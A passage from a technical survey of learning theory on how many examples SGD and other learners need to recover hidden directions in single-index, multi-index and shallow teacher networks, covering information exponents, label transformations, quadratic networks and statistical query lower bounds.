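The student's activation usually differs from the link function. If its Hermite coefficients are bₖ, then cₖ² in the slope becomes cₖbₖ, and a degree that either function lacks contributes nothing. A ReLU node without a bias has b₃ = 0, so the target z³ − 3z gives it no average gradient toward the hidden direction. A nonzero bias b restores that gradient by making b₃ = −b·e^(−b²/2)/√(12π). The signs of the products cₖbₖ also matter. Ben Arous and colleagues describe a mismatch where the loss is −ρ² + ρ⁴ plus a constant, and the student stops at an overlap of 0.71. If the lowest-degree term has the wrong sign, the student does not escape from ρ = 0 in polynomial time.

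### The limit for correlational queries

A learner restricted to averages of the label times a function of the input can do better than online SGD, but only up to a point. The lower bound comes from how similar the candidate targets are:

1. Two random directions u and v have an inner product of about 1/√d. The targets σ(u·x) and σ(v·x), with their means subtracted, therefore have an average product of about d^(−p/2).
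2. No single query can correlate well with many functions that are almost uncorrelated with one another. For a query y·q(x), where q has mean square one, the part of the answer that depends on v is typically of order d^(−p/4).
3. If the tolerance τ is larger than this, the adversary can give the same answer for nearly every v, so the query rules out almost no directions.
4. Setting τ ≈ 1/√n for n examples gives n ≈ d^(p/2), unless the learner makes exponentially many queries.

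For p = 3 this is d^1.5, compared with d² for online SGD. Online SGD does worse because it uses only the slope at its current position. Damian and colleagues close the gap by running online SGD on a smoothed loss. The smoothed loss at w is the average loss over points reached by moving a distance λ from w in a random direction z perpendicular to w, then rescaling to length one.

For p = 3 and large λ, the smoothed version of ρ³ is approximately

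(ρ³ + 3ρλ²/d)/λ³

because z·v has mean square 1/d and its odd powers average out. The slope is 3(ρ² + λ²/d)/λ³. At a random start, where ρ² ≈ 1/d, the bracket is about λ² times larger than without smoothing. The division by λ³ does no harm, since the noise in the gradient shrinks by the same factor as long as λ is at most d^(1/4). With λ = d^(1/4), the student needs about d^1.5 examples to reach an overlap of d^(−1/4), and about as many again to reach one of order one.

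The method reaches loss ε with about d^(p/2) + d/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors. In experiments with p = 3, 4 and 5 and dimensions from 256 to 8,192, the number of examples needed grew roughly as d^(p/2). Damian and colleagues conjecture that the noise of ordinary mini-batch SGD can smooth the loss by itself if the step and batch sizes are right.

### Transforming the labels

The count d^(p/2) binds only learners that use the label linearly. For the target z³ − 3z, a threshold on the label makes the problem easy. Since

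z³ − 3z − 2 = (z − 2)(z + 1)²

the label exceeds 2 exactly when v·x exceeds 2, which happens for 2.3% of inputs. The average of those inputs is 2.37v plus noise. With d = 1,000 and 10,000 examples, about 228 inputs pass the threshold and the noise in their average has length 2.1, so the average has an overlap of about 0.75 with v. Online SGD would need on the order of a million examples.

*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this idea with the generative exponent p*, the lowest information exponent that any transformation T(y) of the label can produce. Equivalently, p* is the smallest k ≥ 1 for which knowing the label changes the average of hₖ(v·x). For the cubic z³ − 3z, cubing the label is enough to give p* = 1, since E[(z³ − 3z)³z] = 324 is nonzero. Among non-constant polynomials, the even ones have p*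 = 2, because z and −z give the same label, and all others have p* = 1.

Targets that are not polynomials can be harder to learn. The target z²e^(−z²) has generative exponent p* = 4. Almost every label it produces comes from two values of z², one below 1 and one above. Given the label, each value has a probability proportional to 1/|z² − 1|, so the average of z² − 1 is zero. No transformation of the label therefore correlates with the degree-two term z² − 1. Damian and colleagues also constructed smooth targets with any generative exponent.

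When p* is at least 2, a statistical query learner that makes polynomially many queries provably needs about d^(p*/2) examples. An algorithm that matches this bound transforms the labels, averages their product with the degree-p* Hermite tensor of the inputs, and sums out all but one or two of the tensor's indices. It then estimates the hidden direction v from the resulting vector or matrix and refines that estimate. For p* = 4 this takes about d² examples, although about d would be enough to identify v with unlimited computation.

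In *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) reached the same rate with a two-layer network, using gradient steps that combine label transformations with random weight perturbations. In their experiments on z²e^(−z²), the number of examples needed grew roughly as d². If v has only k non-zero entries, with k well below √d, a variant of the method needs about k^(p*) examples. For d = 10,000, k = 10 and p* = 4, it needs about 10,000 examples instead of 100 million.

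### Reusing examples

Gradient descent that uses an example twice transforms the labels by itself, because the second gradient contains y inside σ′, where σ is now the student's activation. The first step, of size η, shifts w·x by about ηd·yσ′(w·x), since |x|² ≈ d. Expanding the second gradient in powers of this shift gives

yσ′(w·x) + ηd·y²σ″(w·x)σ′(w·x) + ½(ηd)²·y³σ‴(w·x)σ′(w·x)² + …

all multiplied by x. For the cubic target, the y² term has information exponent 2 and the y³ term has information exponent 1, so the pull towards v no longer depends on a small overlap.

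*The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) proves that two steps on the same batch of order d examples, where d is the input dimension, give the network a constant overlap with the hidden directions of many such targets. In an experiment with d = 5,000 and 15,000 examples, a network learned the hidden direction of a cubic target in two steps, while descent on fresh batches learned nothing. Both methods failed on the degree-four Hermite polynomial, which is even. The paper proves that no fixed number of steps on order d examples finds a hidden direction v if every function of the label has an average product of zero with v·x, as happens when the target is even.

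Lee, Oko, Suzuki and Wu extended this to low prediction error in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*. They proved that every polynomial has some power with information exponent at most 2, or exactly 1 if the polynomial is not even. Their network therefore learns any polynomial of v·x from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors and a constant that grows exponentially with the degree. For other targets with generative exponent p* above 2, it needs about d^(p*−1) examples.

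The algorithm differs somewhat from ordinary training. It draws a fresh batch every two steps, trains the hidden weights before the output weights, mixes each new weight vector with the previous one, and gives the nodes random polynomial activations. The paper also reports a simpler experiment with 1,024 ReLU nodes and the cubic target. Gradient descent that reused one batch reached low test error with a number of examples proportional to d, while online SGD had found no hidden direction after order d² examples.

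For z³ − 3z in 1,000 dimensions, leaving out constants and logarithms, the counts are:

| Method | Examples | For d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel method | d³/6 | 167,000,000 |
| Online SGD | d² | 1,000,000 |
| Online SGD on a smoothed loss | d^1.5 | 31,600 |
| SGD with two steps per batch | d | 1,000 |

### The size of the step

Each extra power of the label in the expansion above carries a factor of ηd, so reusing examples helps only if the steps are large. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2025) proves that the number of examples needed goes from about d^(p*−1) to about d^(p−1) as the first of the two step sizes shrinks.

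For the cubic, the y³ term pulls with a strength of about (ηd)², while the ordinary term pulls with ρ², which is 1/d at the start. By the same signal-to-noise estimate as before, the student needs about d/(ηd)² examples, up to the d² it would need without reuse. For d = 1,000, a step size of 1/d requires about 1,000 examples, and a step size ten times smaller requires about 100,000. Reuse no longer helps when the step size is below about d^(−3/2), which is 0.00003 for this d.

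Tsiolis and colleagues also get a label transformation from a network that sees each example in only one round of training. They first update the output weight by an amount proportional to y, then update the hidden weights. The gradient for the hidden weights is the output weight multiplied by a term that contains y, so it now contains y². This brings the number of examples needed close to d when the square of the link function has information exponent 1 or 2, but again only if the step size for the output weights is large enough.

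It is unclear whether gradient flow on the empirical loss, the limit of infinitely small steps on a fixed data set, benefits from reusing examples. It reuses every example constantly, but Tsiolis and colleagues point out that the best proven bounds for it still depend on the information exponent. Dandi and colleagues expect it to benefit from reuse too, because the weights become correlated with the particular examples over time. The experiment with 1,024 ReLU nodes used small steps and supports their view, but it does not settle what happens in the limit.

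### Full-batch descent on even targets

For an even target such as z², no transformation brings the exponent below 2, and online SGD needs about d log d examples. Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* whether many passes over the data can remove the log d factor.

For the link function z², they proved that gradient flow on the sphere ends up almost perpendicular to the hidden direction v unless the number of examples n is at least of order d log d. The proof covers flow that minimises the correlation loss, the average of −y times the student's output. This flow turns w towards the top eigenvector of Σ yᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ, summed over the n examples. The signal along v contributes about 3n to this matrix, but the example with the largest label, about 2 log n, contributes 2d log n in the direction of its own input. When n is below order d log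 d, that one example outweighs the signal.

Cutting off the link function at large values removes these outliers. Full-batch flow then reaches a constant overlap with v from order d examples, while online SGD with the same truncated function still needs d log d. On the squared loss, full-batch gradient descent from a small initialization recovers v exactly in about log d steps. Full-batch training saves a log d factor in examples, which is about 7 at d = 1,000. This saving comes from repeated passes over the data, whereas the earlier gains came from a hidden transformation of the labels.

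### Lower bounds without an adversary

The statistical query bounds let an adversary choose the errors, but the noise in SGD comes from the data. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, proved a lower bound for ordinary SGD with one fresh example per step and no restriction to the sphere. The bound also covers deep networks if the input enters through a linear first layer.

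For a single node, each gradient is a number aₜ times the input xₜ, so after T steps

w = w₀ − η(a₁x₁ + … + a_T x_T)

If the aₜ did not depend on the inputs, the sum would be a random walk. Its length would grow like √(dT) and its component along v like √T, so the overlap would stay near 1/√d. Barzilai and Shamir prove that the same scaling holds when the aₜ do depend on the inputs, provided that the average gradient is tiny and that rare, huge values of aₜ do not dominate. SGD then needs about d^(p−1) examples for p ≥ 2, up to logarithms. On periodic targets, two-layer networks need more examples than any polynomial in d. The proof relies on a fresh example at each step, so it does not rule out the gains from reusing examples.

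### Several directions and the leap

A multi-index target depends on a few coordinates, x₁ = v₁·x, x₂ = v₂·x and so on, along unknown perpendicular directions. Two examples to compare are x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₁x₂x₃. A student node's overlaps with v₁, v₂ and v₃ are written ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃.

The product x₁x₂x₃ contributes a term proportional to ρ₁ρ₂ρ₃ to the correlation between node and target. The gradient of this term with respect to ρ₁ is proportional to ρ₂ρ₃, which is about 1/d at a random start, and the same holds for the other two overlaps. The signal is as weak as for a single direction with p = 3, so online SGD needs about d² examples.

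Adding x₁ to the target gives ρ₁ a constant pull, and the student finds the first direction after about d examples. Then ρ₁ is of order one, and the pull on ρ₂ is proportional to ρ₃ alone, which is about 1/√d. As in the p = 2 case, finding the remaining directions takes about d log d examples. In 1,000 dimensions, the extra term reduces the number of examples needed from about a million to several thousand, up to constants.

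Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, defined the leap exponent for targets that depend on a few directions. Given an ordering of the non-zero terms in the target's Hermite expansion, each term is assigned the sum of its degrees in the coordinates that no earlier term contains. The leap is the largest of these sums, minimized over all orderings. For example, x₁x₂x₃ has leap 3, x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 2, and the staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 1. For a target that depends on one direction, the leap equals the information exponent.

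Abbe and colleagues conjecture that online SGD needs about d^(leap−1) steps, or about d if the leap is 1. They proved a version for two-layer networks with smooth activations, training one layer at a time on targets whose terms build on one another with growing leaps. In an experiment with inputs of ±1 and d = 100, they trained both layers together on

x₁ + x₁x₂⋯x₅ + x₁x₂⋯x₉ + x₁x₂⋯x₁₄

The student found the terms one after another, and the error dropped with each one and plateaued in between. The largest leap is 5, which corresponds to about d⁴ = 10⁸ steps. By the same formula, learning the last product alone would take about d¹³ = 10²⁶ steps.

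With inputs of ±1, a product of k coordinates is a parity, whose sign depends on whether the number of −1s is even or odd. Its leap is k, and transforming the labels does not lower it, because the label takes only two values and any function of it has the form a + by. With Gaussian inputs, squaring x₁x₂x₃ gives x₁²x₂²x₃², whose Hermite expansion has a degree-two term in each coordinate alone, so the leap falls to 2. Efficient statistical query learners cannot learn parities when the set of coordinates is unknown and its size is unrestricted, although Gaussian elimination finds the set from about d examples. Barzilai and Shamir cite parities as a case where the statistical query prediction for SGD is incomplete, since SGD on a specially built network can learn them.

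With Gaussian inputs, the leap can depend on the choice of axes. The target x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ seems to have leap 1, because each term adds one coordinate. But with m = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and s = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, it becomes

√2·m + ½m² − ½s²

and s appears only at degree two. Gaussian inputs have no preferred axes, so the student meets the harder version, finding m quickly and then waiting for s. Abbe and colleagues therefore suggest a leap that does not depend on the axes.

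The teacher with two perpendicular ReLU nodes is a target of this kind, with leap 1 for the bisector and leap 2 for the splitting direction. According to Li and colleagues, most earlier proofs avoid this mixture, either by assuming that the link functions have information exponent 2 or more, or by changing the algorithm or the loss to remove the low-degree part.

All these counts keep the number of hidden directions fixed as d grows. Even with that number fixed, according to *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026), rigorous results for general multi-index targets are scarce because the difficulty depends on how the target combines its directions. The best-understood case is a sum of functions that each depend on one direction. Every teacher network with perpendicular weight vectors has this form.

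## Teachers with many orthogonal nodes, and quadratic networks

Several theorems about a fixed number of hidden directions become useless when that number grows with the dimension d. Later results cover teachers whose width k grows with d, and what can be recovered depends heavily on the activation.

### When each node appears

Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, study the teacher

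f(x) = b₁σ(v₁·x) + … + bₖσ(vₖ·x)

with perpendicular unit vectors vⱼ and positive output weights of very different sizes. The activation is even and its information exponent p is above two, so p is at least four. Student node i contributes |wᵢ|² σ(ŵᵢ·x), where ŵᵢ is the direction of wᵢ, so its length also sets its output weight. Online SGD on the squared loss trains all of this at once, starting from very short random vectors.

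Take σ = h₄ and a teacher with a single node of weight b. With ρ again the overlap between the directions of student and teacher, gradient flow gives

d(ρ²)/dt = 8bρ⁴(1 − ρ²)

While ρ² is small, the solution is ρ² = ρ₀²/(1 − 8bρ₀²t), which blows up at

T = 1/(8bρ₀²)

At half this time ρ² has only doubled. At 90% of it, ρ² is ten times its starting value, which in 1,000 dimensions is still about 0.01. The length follows

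d|w|²/dt = 4|w|²(bρ⁴ − |w|²)

so the node stays short until its direction is nearly right. It then grows exponentially until |w|² = b, and the loss drops by b²/2. For a general exponent p, the time is T = 1/(p(p − 2)cₚ² b ρ₀^(p−2)), where cₚ is the activation's Hermite coefficient at degree p.

Now give the teacher three nodes with weights 1, ½ and ¼ in 1,000 dimensions, and suppose that the student node closest to each one starts at ρ² = 0.001:

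| Teacher weight | Found at time | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 0.656 | 0.156 |
| ½ | 250 | 0.156 | 0.031 |
| ¼ | 500 | 0.031 | 0 |

Each node is learned abruptly. For the node of weight 1, ρ² stays below 0.1 for more than 100 units of time, then rises to 0.9 in 1.7. Online SGD with step size η needs T/η steps to reach time T, and η must stay below about b/d² or the noise overwhelms the signal. With η = 10⁻⁷, the three nodes are learned after 1.25, 2.5 and 5 billion examples.

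The order depends on the starting overlaps as well as on the weights. If the student node closest to the teacher node of weight ½ had started at ρ² = 0.003, it would have arrived at time 83, ahead of the others. Ren and colleagues predict the full matching of student nodes to teacher nodes from the starting point, by repeatedly choosing the remaining pair with the largest bρ₀^(p−2) and setting both nodes aside.

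The theorem shows that SGD follows this schedule closely, even though the student nodes train together. Very short nodes hardly affect one another. Once a student node has fitted a teacher node, that teacher node no longer contributes to the error and stops attracting the other student nodes. If another student node starts with 90% of the first one's ρ², its ρ² has grown only tenfold by the time the first one fits the teacher node. It is therefore still nearly perpendicular to that teacher node and can align with a different one. A student with about k log k nodes recovers all k teacher nodes from d^(p−1) examples, times a polynomial in k and in the inverse of the smallest weight. The proof requires k to be at most a small power of d.

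### Many steps, one smooth curve

In practice, the loss of a large network tends to fall smoothly, as a power of the training time, the amount of data and the size of the network. These power laws are called neural scaling laws. Abrupt steps in the loss can add up to such a smooth law.

Let the teacher's weights be bⱼ = j^(−β) with β > ½, and let every teacher node have an equally close student node at the start. Node j then appears at a time proportional to j^β. The loss left at that point comes from the nodes after j and is proportional to the sum of their squared weights, which is about j^(1−2β)/(2β − 1). Expressing j through t gives

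L ∝ t^(−(2β−1)/β)

For β = 1, the weights are 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, and node j appears at time 125j in the setting of the example. The loss is 0.048 once ten nodes have appeared, at t = 1,250, and 0.005 once a hundred have, at t = 12,500.

A student with m nodes can find about m teacher nodes, up to a logarithmic factor, so the loss levels off at a floor proportional to m^(1−2β). For a fixed budget of m times the number of steps, the best width balances this floor against the error that depends on training time. The loss then scales as the budget to the power −(2β − 1)/(1 + β), which gives an exponent of −⅓ for β = 0.8. Ren and colleagues simulated gradient descent on the population loss with 1,024 teacher nodes in 2,048 dimensions and found a slightly steeper slope, which they attributed to the finite number of teacher nodes.

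Weak nodes need small steps. If the experimenter picks the step size for the weakest node within reach, node j costs about j^(2β) d^(p−1) examples, leaving out powers of k, and after n examples the loss is proportional to

(n/d^(p−1))^(−(2β−1)/(2β))

Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, studied the best possible learner with unlimited computation. Their teacher has a width proportional to d, noisy labels, and an activation with no degree-two term. Using a heuristic argument from statistical physics, supported by simulations, they find that node j becomes recoverable when (n/d)bⱼ² exceeds a fixed multiple of the noise variance plus the remaining error. At that threshold, the best achievable overlap jumps from zero to a positive value. The loss has the same exponent, −(2β−1)/(2β), until the learner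 has found every node, and then falls as 1/n.

The teacher's weights set the slope of the curve, and online SGD's slow search shifts it toward more examples. The number of examples needed scales with d for the ideal learner and with d^(p−1) for SGD. For p = 4 and d = 1,000, these scales differ by a factor of a million.

Nguyen and Barbier also trained ordinary students with Adam, a variant of SGD, on a teacher with 100 nodes. Students with more nodes than could be recovered from the teacher did worse on new inputs because the extra nodes fitted noise.

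### A different function on every direction

The student above has the teacher's activation. *Learning sum of diverse features*, by Oko, Song, Suzuki and Wu, gives every direction its own unknown polynomial:

f(x) = ( f₁(v₁·x) + … + fₖ(vₖ·x) ) / √k

Each fⱼ has information exponent p > 2 and degree q. The directions are nearly orthogonal, as random directions are when k is somewhat below √d.

The method trains one layer at a time. Online SGD first turns each hidden vector to increase the correlation between its node's output and the label, ignoring the other student nodes. A convex regression on fresh examples then fits the output weights. This takes about kd^(p−1) examples, while a kernel method needs about d^q. The factor k arises because each feature enters the label with a weight of only 1/√k, and the number of examples needed grows as the inverse square of that weight.

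One experiment, with 16 features of type h₃ in 64 dimensions, trained 8,192 ReLU nodes with random biases for a million steps. Some student nodes ended almost exactly along teacher directions, but none did in the kernel regime.

When each student node trains without regard to the others, strong features keep attracting nodes even after they have been fitted. A node therefore learns a weak feature only if it starts much closer to it than to any strong one. If the leading coefficients differ by a factor r, the node's initial overlap with the weak feature must be at least r^(1/(p−2)) times its largest overlap with the others. Random overlaps are nearly Gaussian, so this happens with probability about k^(−C), where C = r^(2/(p−2)), and the student needs on the order of k^C nodes. For r = 10, p = 4 and k = 16 features, that is 16¹⁰, or about a trillion nodes. Training on the full squared loss,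 as Ren and colleagues do, avoids this problem because fitted features stop attracting nodes.

Oko and colleagues also prove a lower bound for learners restricted to correlational queries. By the usual conversion from tolerance to sample size, such a learner needs about kd^(p/2) examples. This is k times the number needed for a single direction, but fewer than the kd^(p−1) their algorithm uses.

Transforming the labels can fail to help when the teacher sums many features, even though every polynomial of one direction has a power with information exponent at most two. With k features in the sum, the s-th power of a single feature enters a smooth function of the label with a factor of only k^(−s/2), and noise in the labels makes the relevant functions smooth. Oko and colleagues show that for any K and ℓ there is a polynomial whose first K powers all have a zero average product with h₁, …, h_ℓ.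 A learner then gets nothing useful from the first K powers, and the later ones have tiny factors. If k grows as any fixed positive power of d, the number of examples that statistical query learners need can be an arbitrarily high power of d.

With unlimited computation, about kd/ε² examples would be enough to reach error ε. The hard polynomials are unusual, though. The explicit example for K = ℓ = 2 already has degree 20, and the theorem does not show that any commonly used activation is hard.

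### Degree two finds the subspace only

Both training results require p > 2. Ren and Lee (2024), in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models*, explain what goes wrong at two. Take k perpendicular teacher nodes of equal weight with activation h₂ + h_q, where q > 2, and a student node with overlaps ρ₁, …, ρₖ. If the student node moves to increase its correlation with the label, the ratio of two squared overlaps changes at the relative rate

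2q(ρᵢ^(q−2) − ρⱼ^(q−2))

The degree-two term cancels because it makes all the overlaps grow in proportion. It pulls the node into the teacher's subspace, but only the higher-degree term makes the node favour one teacher node over another.

Training needs fewer examples with both terms than with the higher one alone. The degree-two term moves the student node into the teacher nodes' subspace, where its overlaps with them are around 1/√k instead of 1/√d, so it then takes far fewer steps to align with a single teacher node. Ren and Lee prove that online SGD needs about dk^(q−1) examples, compared with kd^(q−1) without the degree-two term. For d = 10,000, k = 100 and q = 4, that is about 10¹⁰ examples instead of 10¹⁴.

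### A quadratic network is a matrix

With σ(z) = z² there is no higher term, and the separate nodes are gone for good. Put the student's weight vectors into the columns of a matrix W. With output weights of one, the network computes

g(x) = Σ (wᵢ·x)² = xᵀWWᵀx

For any orthogonal matrix O, (WO)(WO)ᵀ = WOOᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ, so the weights WO give the same output as W on every input. Conversely, two students that give the same output on every input have the same WWᵀ, because a quadratic form determines its symmetric matrix.

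The data therefore fix WWᵀ and nothing else. For example,

(2x₁)² + x₂² = (√2·x₁ + x₂/√2)² + (√2·x₁ − x₂/√2)²

The nodes on the left are perpendicular, and those on the right are 53 degrees apart. If we know beforehand that the teacher's nodes are perpendicular and have different strengths, we can recover them as the eigenvectors of the matrix. But we can't learn those two facts from the examples.

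### How many examples determine the matrix

The squared loss is a convex function of A = WWᵀ. Sarao Mannelli, Vanden-Eijnden and Zdeborová (2020) use this convexity in *Optimization and Generalization of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Functions* to study students with at least d nodes, which can represent every matrix A without negative eigenvalues. They prove that gradient flow on the training examples, started from random weights, always reaches zero training loss.

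With few examples, however, many matrices fit the labels exactly, and training may end at the wrong one. The paper calls these spurious minima, although their training loss is zero. Each example gives one linear equation in the entries of A, xᵀAx = y, and a symmetric matrix has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, or 5,050 for d = 100. Because A has no negative eigenvalues, far fewer examples are enough to determine it.

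For a teacher with one node, the threshold is two examples per dimension. Below it, wrong fits exist with probability tending to one as d grows. Above it, the probability that the teacher is the only fit stays above zero. For a teacher with k < d nodes, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues count unknowns. The difference between A and the teacher's matrix has at most k negative eigenvalues. Rotate the coordinates so that its block on the other d − k directions is diagonal. That leaves d − k entries in this block, k(d − k) entries linking it to the rest, and k(k + 1)/2 in the remaining block. The total is

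d(k + 1) − k(k + 1)/2

which for d = 100 and five teacher nodes is 585. The count is a heuristic, but simulations in up to 16 dimensions agree with it.

Spare nodes reduce the number of examples needed. According to a numerical study that the paper cites, a one-node student needs about 7d examples to learn a one-node teacher, compared with 2d for the wide student. But spare nodes also slow the end of training, as they do for ReLU nodes. On the population loss, the student's eigenvalues in directions outside the teacher's span shrink only like 1/t, so the loss falls like 1/t². If the teacher has d or more nodes, there are no such directions and the loss falls exponentially.

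These rates come from a non-rigorous calculation for large d. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) derives equations for the late stage of training on a finite sample when the width is proportional to d, but some steps of this derivation are also not rigorous.

### SGD on quadratic teachers

Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions*, prove scaling laws for quadratic teachers with weights bⱼ = j^(−β) and a width k that grows more slowly than d. They assume the teacher's vectors are perpendicular, which loses no generality because the eigenvectors of the teacher's matrix can always be chosen perpendicular.

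For each teacher vector vⱼ, let gⱼ be the squared length of its projection onto the space that the student's m vectors span. Ignoring the interaction between directions, and in suitable units of time, gradient flow gives

dgⱼ/dt = bⱼgⱼ(1 − gⱼ)

At a random start, gⱼ is about m/d, so it reaches one half at about t = log(d/m)/bⱼ. *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow* (2024) proves that the search time is logarithmic in d for exponent p = 2 and of order d^(p/2−1) for p of three or more.

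The directions interact, and there are too many to track one by one. But the matrix of projections follows a closed equation that preserves order, so a larger starting matrix stays larger at all times. Ben Arous and colleagues bound the true path above and below by two paths that start from diagonal matrices. The directions do not interact on these two paths, and both paths have the same limit as d grows.

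In the limit, each gⱼ then jumps from zero to one on a time scale of log d. At realistic sizes the rise is gradual. With d = 1,000 and one student node, gⱼ for a direction of weight one reaches one half at t = 6.9 and takes 4.4 units of time to go from 0.1 to 0.9.

Summing over directions gives the same law as before, with loss of order t^(−(2β−1)/β) + m^(−(2β−1)) for β > ½, where t is in units of log d. Online SGD reaches this loss with about d examples, up to logarithmic factors, while a kernel method needs d². This version of SGD keeps the student's vectors perpendicular to one another and sets their lengths in a short final fit. For β < ½, many weak directions matter, and the bound on the number of examples becomes dk^(1+β). Ben Arous and colleagues conjecture that dk examples are enough.

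The exponent does not depend on the activation being exactly quadratic. *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any even functions with a degree-two term, direction j becomes detectable at about j^(2β)d examples. The proof lets d grow first, then the number of directions. No method can beat the resulting loss curve, and a spectral method, which amounts to gradient descent with very small steps on a modified loss, achieves it.

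### What ReLU teachers lack

The proofs for separate nodes depend on assumptions that an ordinary ReLU teacher violates.

A high information exponent keeps the student nodes apart. Each one barely moves until its largest advantage towards a teacher node dominates, so different student nodes learn different teacher nodes. The ReLU's degree-one term pulls every student node towards the same vector, Σbⱼvⱼ, which causes the collapse that Li and colleagues proved for two nodes.

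If the activation is even, a student node with a negative overlap with a teacher direction v can settle at −v, where it computes the same function as it would at v. For a ReLU student, a node at −v is the reversed node found in the spurious minima. Ren and colleagues assume evenness for convenience.

When the teacher's weight vectors are perpendicular, the other teacher nodes don't affect a student node that has already found one. Oko and colleagues allow overlaps between the vectors of up to about 1/k, but the weight vectors of a general ReLU teacher may overlap much more. Assuming perpendicular vectors loses no generality only in the quadratic case.

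Subtracting the linear part of the labels before training closes part of the gap. This leaves the even part, ½Σbⱼ|vⱼ·x|. After centring, |z| is even, has terms at degrees two and four, and meets Ren and Lee's conditions on the activation. A student with |z| nodes would then recover orthogonal teacher nodes of equal weight from about dk³ examples. This approach changes both the labels and the student, and it still requires orthogonal teacher nodes.

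The evidence for plain ReLU students trained on the original labels is only experimental. Ben Arous and colleagues trained students with 32 to 512 ReLU nodes on a teacher with 2,400 perpendicular ReLU nodes in 5,000 dimensions, using gradient descent on the population loss. The loss first dropped as the student fitted the degree-one term with a single direction. It then fell as a power of time, with an exponent close to the one they had proved for quadratic networks. Late in training the slope changed again. This last phase disappeared when they replaced the ReLU with h₁ + h₂, which suggests that the higher Hermite terms cause it. They conjecture that SGD on common activations goes through such phases in general, but nobody has proved it.

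## Networks with positive and negative output weights

Most of the teachers so far had positive output weights, and the proofs rely on this. In the Hermite form of the loss, the student has to match the table Σ bⱼvⱼ^⊗q at every degree q that the activation contains. If all the bⱼ are positive, a table of even degree cannot be zero, because contracting it with q copies of a vector u gives Σ bⱼ(vⱼ·u)^q, which is positive unless u is perpendicular to every teacher vector. If the signs are mixed, the terms can cancel, and some teachers have zero tables at every degree up to a large one. Gradient descent then gets almost no signal at the start.

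Mixed output signs alone do not make a network hard to learn. The linear function u·x is a difference of two ReLU nodes, and Tinaz and colleagues proved that gradient descent learns it from about d examples. Its degree-one table is nonzero, and it needs only two nodes, whereas the hard teachers combine many.

### Sums that cancel every low degree

Goel and colleagues choose a set S of p input coordinates and give the teacher one node for each way of putting plus and minus signs on them, which makes k = 2^p nodes. A node's weight vector has entries ±1/√p on S and zeros elsewhere, and its output weight is the product of its p signs. For p = 2 and ReLU nodes, the four nodes add up to

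f(x) = (|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|)/√2

This is √2 times the smaller of |x₁| and |x₂|, with the sign of the product x₁x₂.

Flipping the sign of one coordinate in S turns each node into another node with the opposite output weight, so the teacher's output changes sign. The flip does not change the Gaussian input distribution. Each term of a polynomial of degree below p lacks some coordinate of S. Flipping that coordinate leaves the term unchanged and reverses the sign of the teacher's output, so the average of their product equals its own negative and is zero. The teacher's Hermite expansion therefore has no terms below degree p.

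The same argument applies to two teachers with different sets S and T of p coordinates. Some coordinate is in S but not in T, and flipping it changes the sign of only the first teacher, so the average product of the two teachers is also zero. With d inputs there are d choose p such teachers, and every two of them are uncorrelated.

The cancellation must not make the network's output zero everywhere. With ReLU nodes, this happens when p is odd and at least three. For even p, the mean square of the output is 0.73 at p = 2, 0.30 at p = 4 and 2.1 at p = 10. Goel and colleagues prove that the root mean square shrinks at most exponentially in p.

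### How little one query reveals

We rescale the teachers so that each output has mean square one, and each correlational query uses a function q with mean square one. The adversary answers zero whenever the true answer is within the tolerance τ of zero.

The teachers are uncorrelated and have mean square one, so they behave like perpendicular unit vectors. By Bessel's inequality, the squares of their average products with q add up to at most one. So at most 1/τ² teachers have an average product with q larger than τ in absolute value, and the answer "zero" rules out only those. A learner that starts with N possible teachers needs about Nτ² queries to find the right one.

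In 1,000 dimensions with p = 10, the teacher has 1,024 nodes and the number of candidate teachers, N, is 2.6 × 10²³. With a tolerance of 0.001, which corresponds to about a million examples, each query rules out at most a million teachers, so the learner needs at least 2.6 × 10¹⁷ queries. A student with a million weights makes a million queries per gradient step, so it would need at least 260 billion steps.

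The theorem of Goel and colleagues covers ReLU and sigmoid nodes. At a suitable tolerance of order d^(−Θ(p)), a correlational learner needs d^(Ω(p)) queries, which is d^(Ω(log k)) because p = log₂ k. If p grows like log d, the teacher's width is polynomial in d, but the number of queries grows faster than any polynomial. The bound applies even if the learner only needs a correlation of e^(−O(p)) with the teacher.

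The bound covers gradient descent on the squared loss for any model of polynomial size, including very wide student networks, and it still holds if the learner adds noise to each gradient. Goel and colleagues also include the logistic loss in the form log(1 + e^g) − yg, whose gradient is linear in the label y.

The bound is stronger for classification, where the labels are random, equal to +1 or −1, and their average is an odd, increasing function of the network's output, such as tanh. Since the label takes only two values, every statistical query reduces to a correlational one. The bound therefore holds for all statistical query learners and for gradient descent on any loss computable in polynomial time.

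In an experiment with 14 inputs and a target of 256 ReLU nodes, Goel and colleagues trained a student with 1,280 ReLU nodes on 6,000 examples. The training error fell to nearly zero, but the test error stayed high. This agrees with the theorem but is weak evidence for it, because the student had 20,481 parameters and could overfit many other targets. With 14 inputs there are also only 3,003 possible sets S, few enough to try one by one.

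### Alternating signs in a hidden plane

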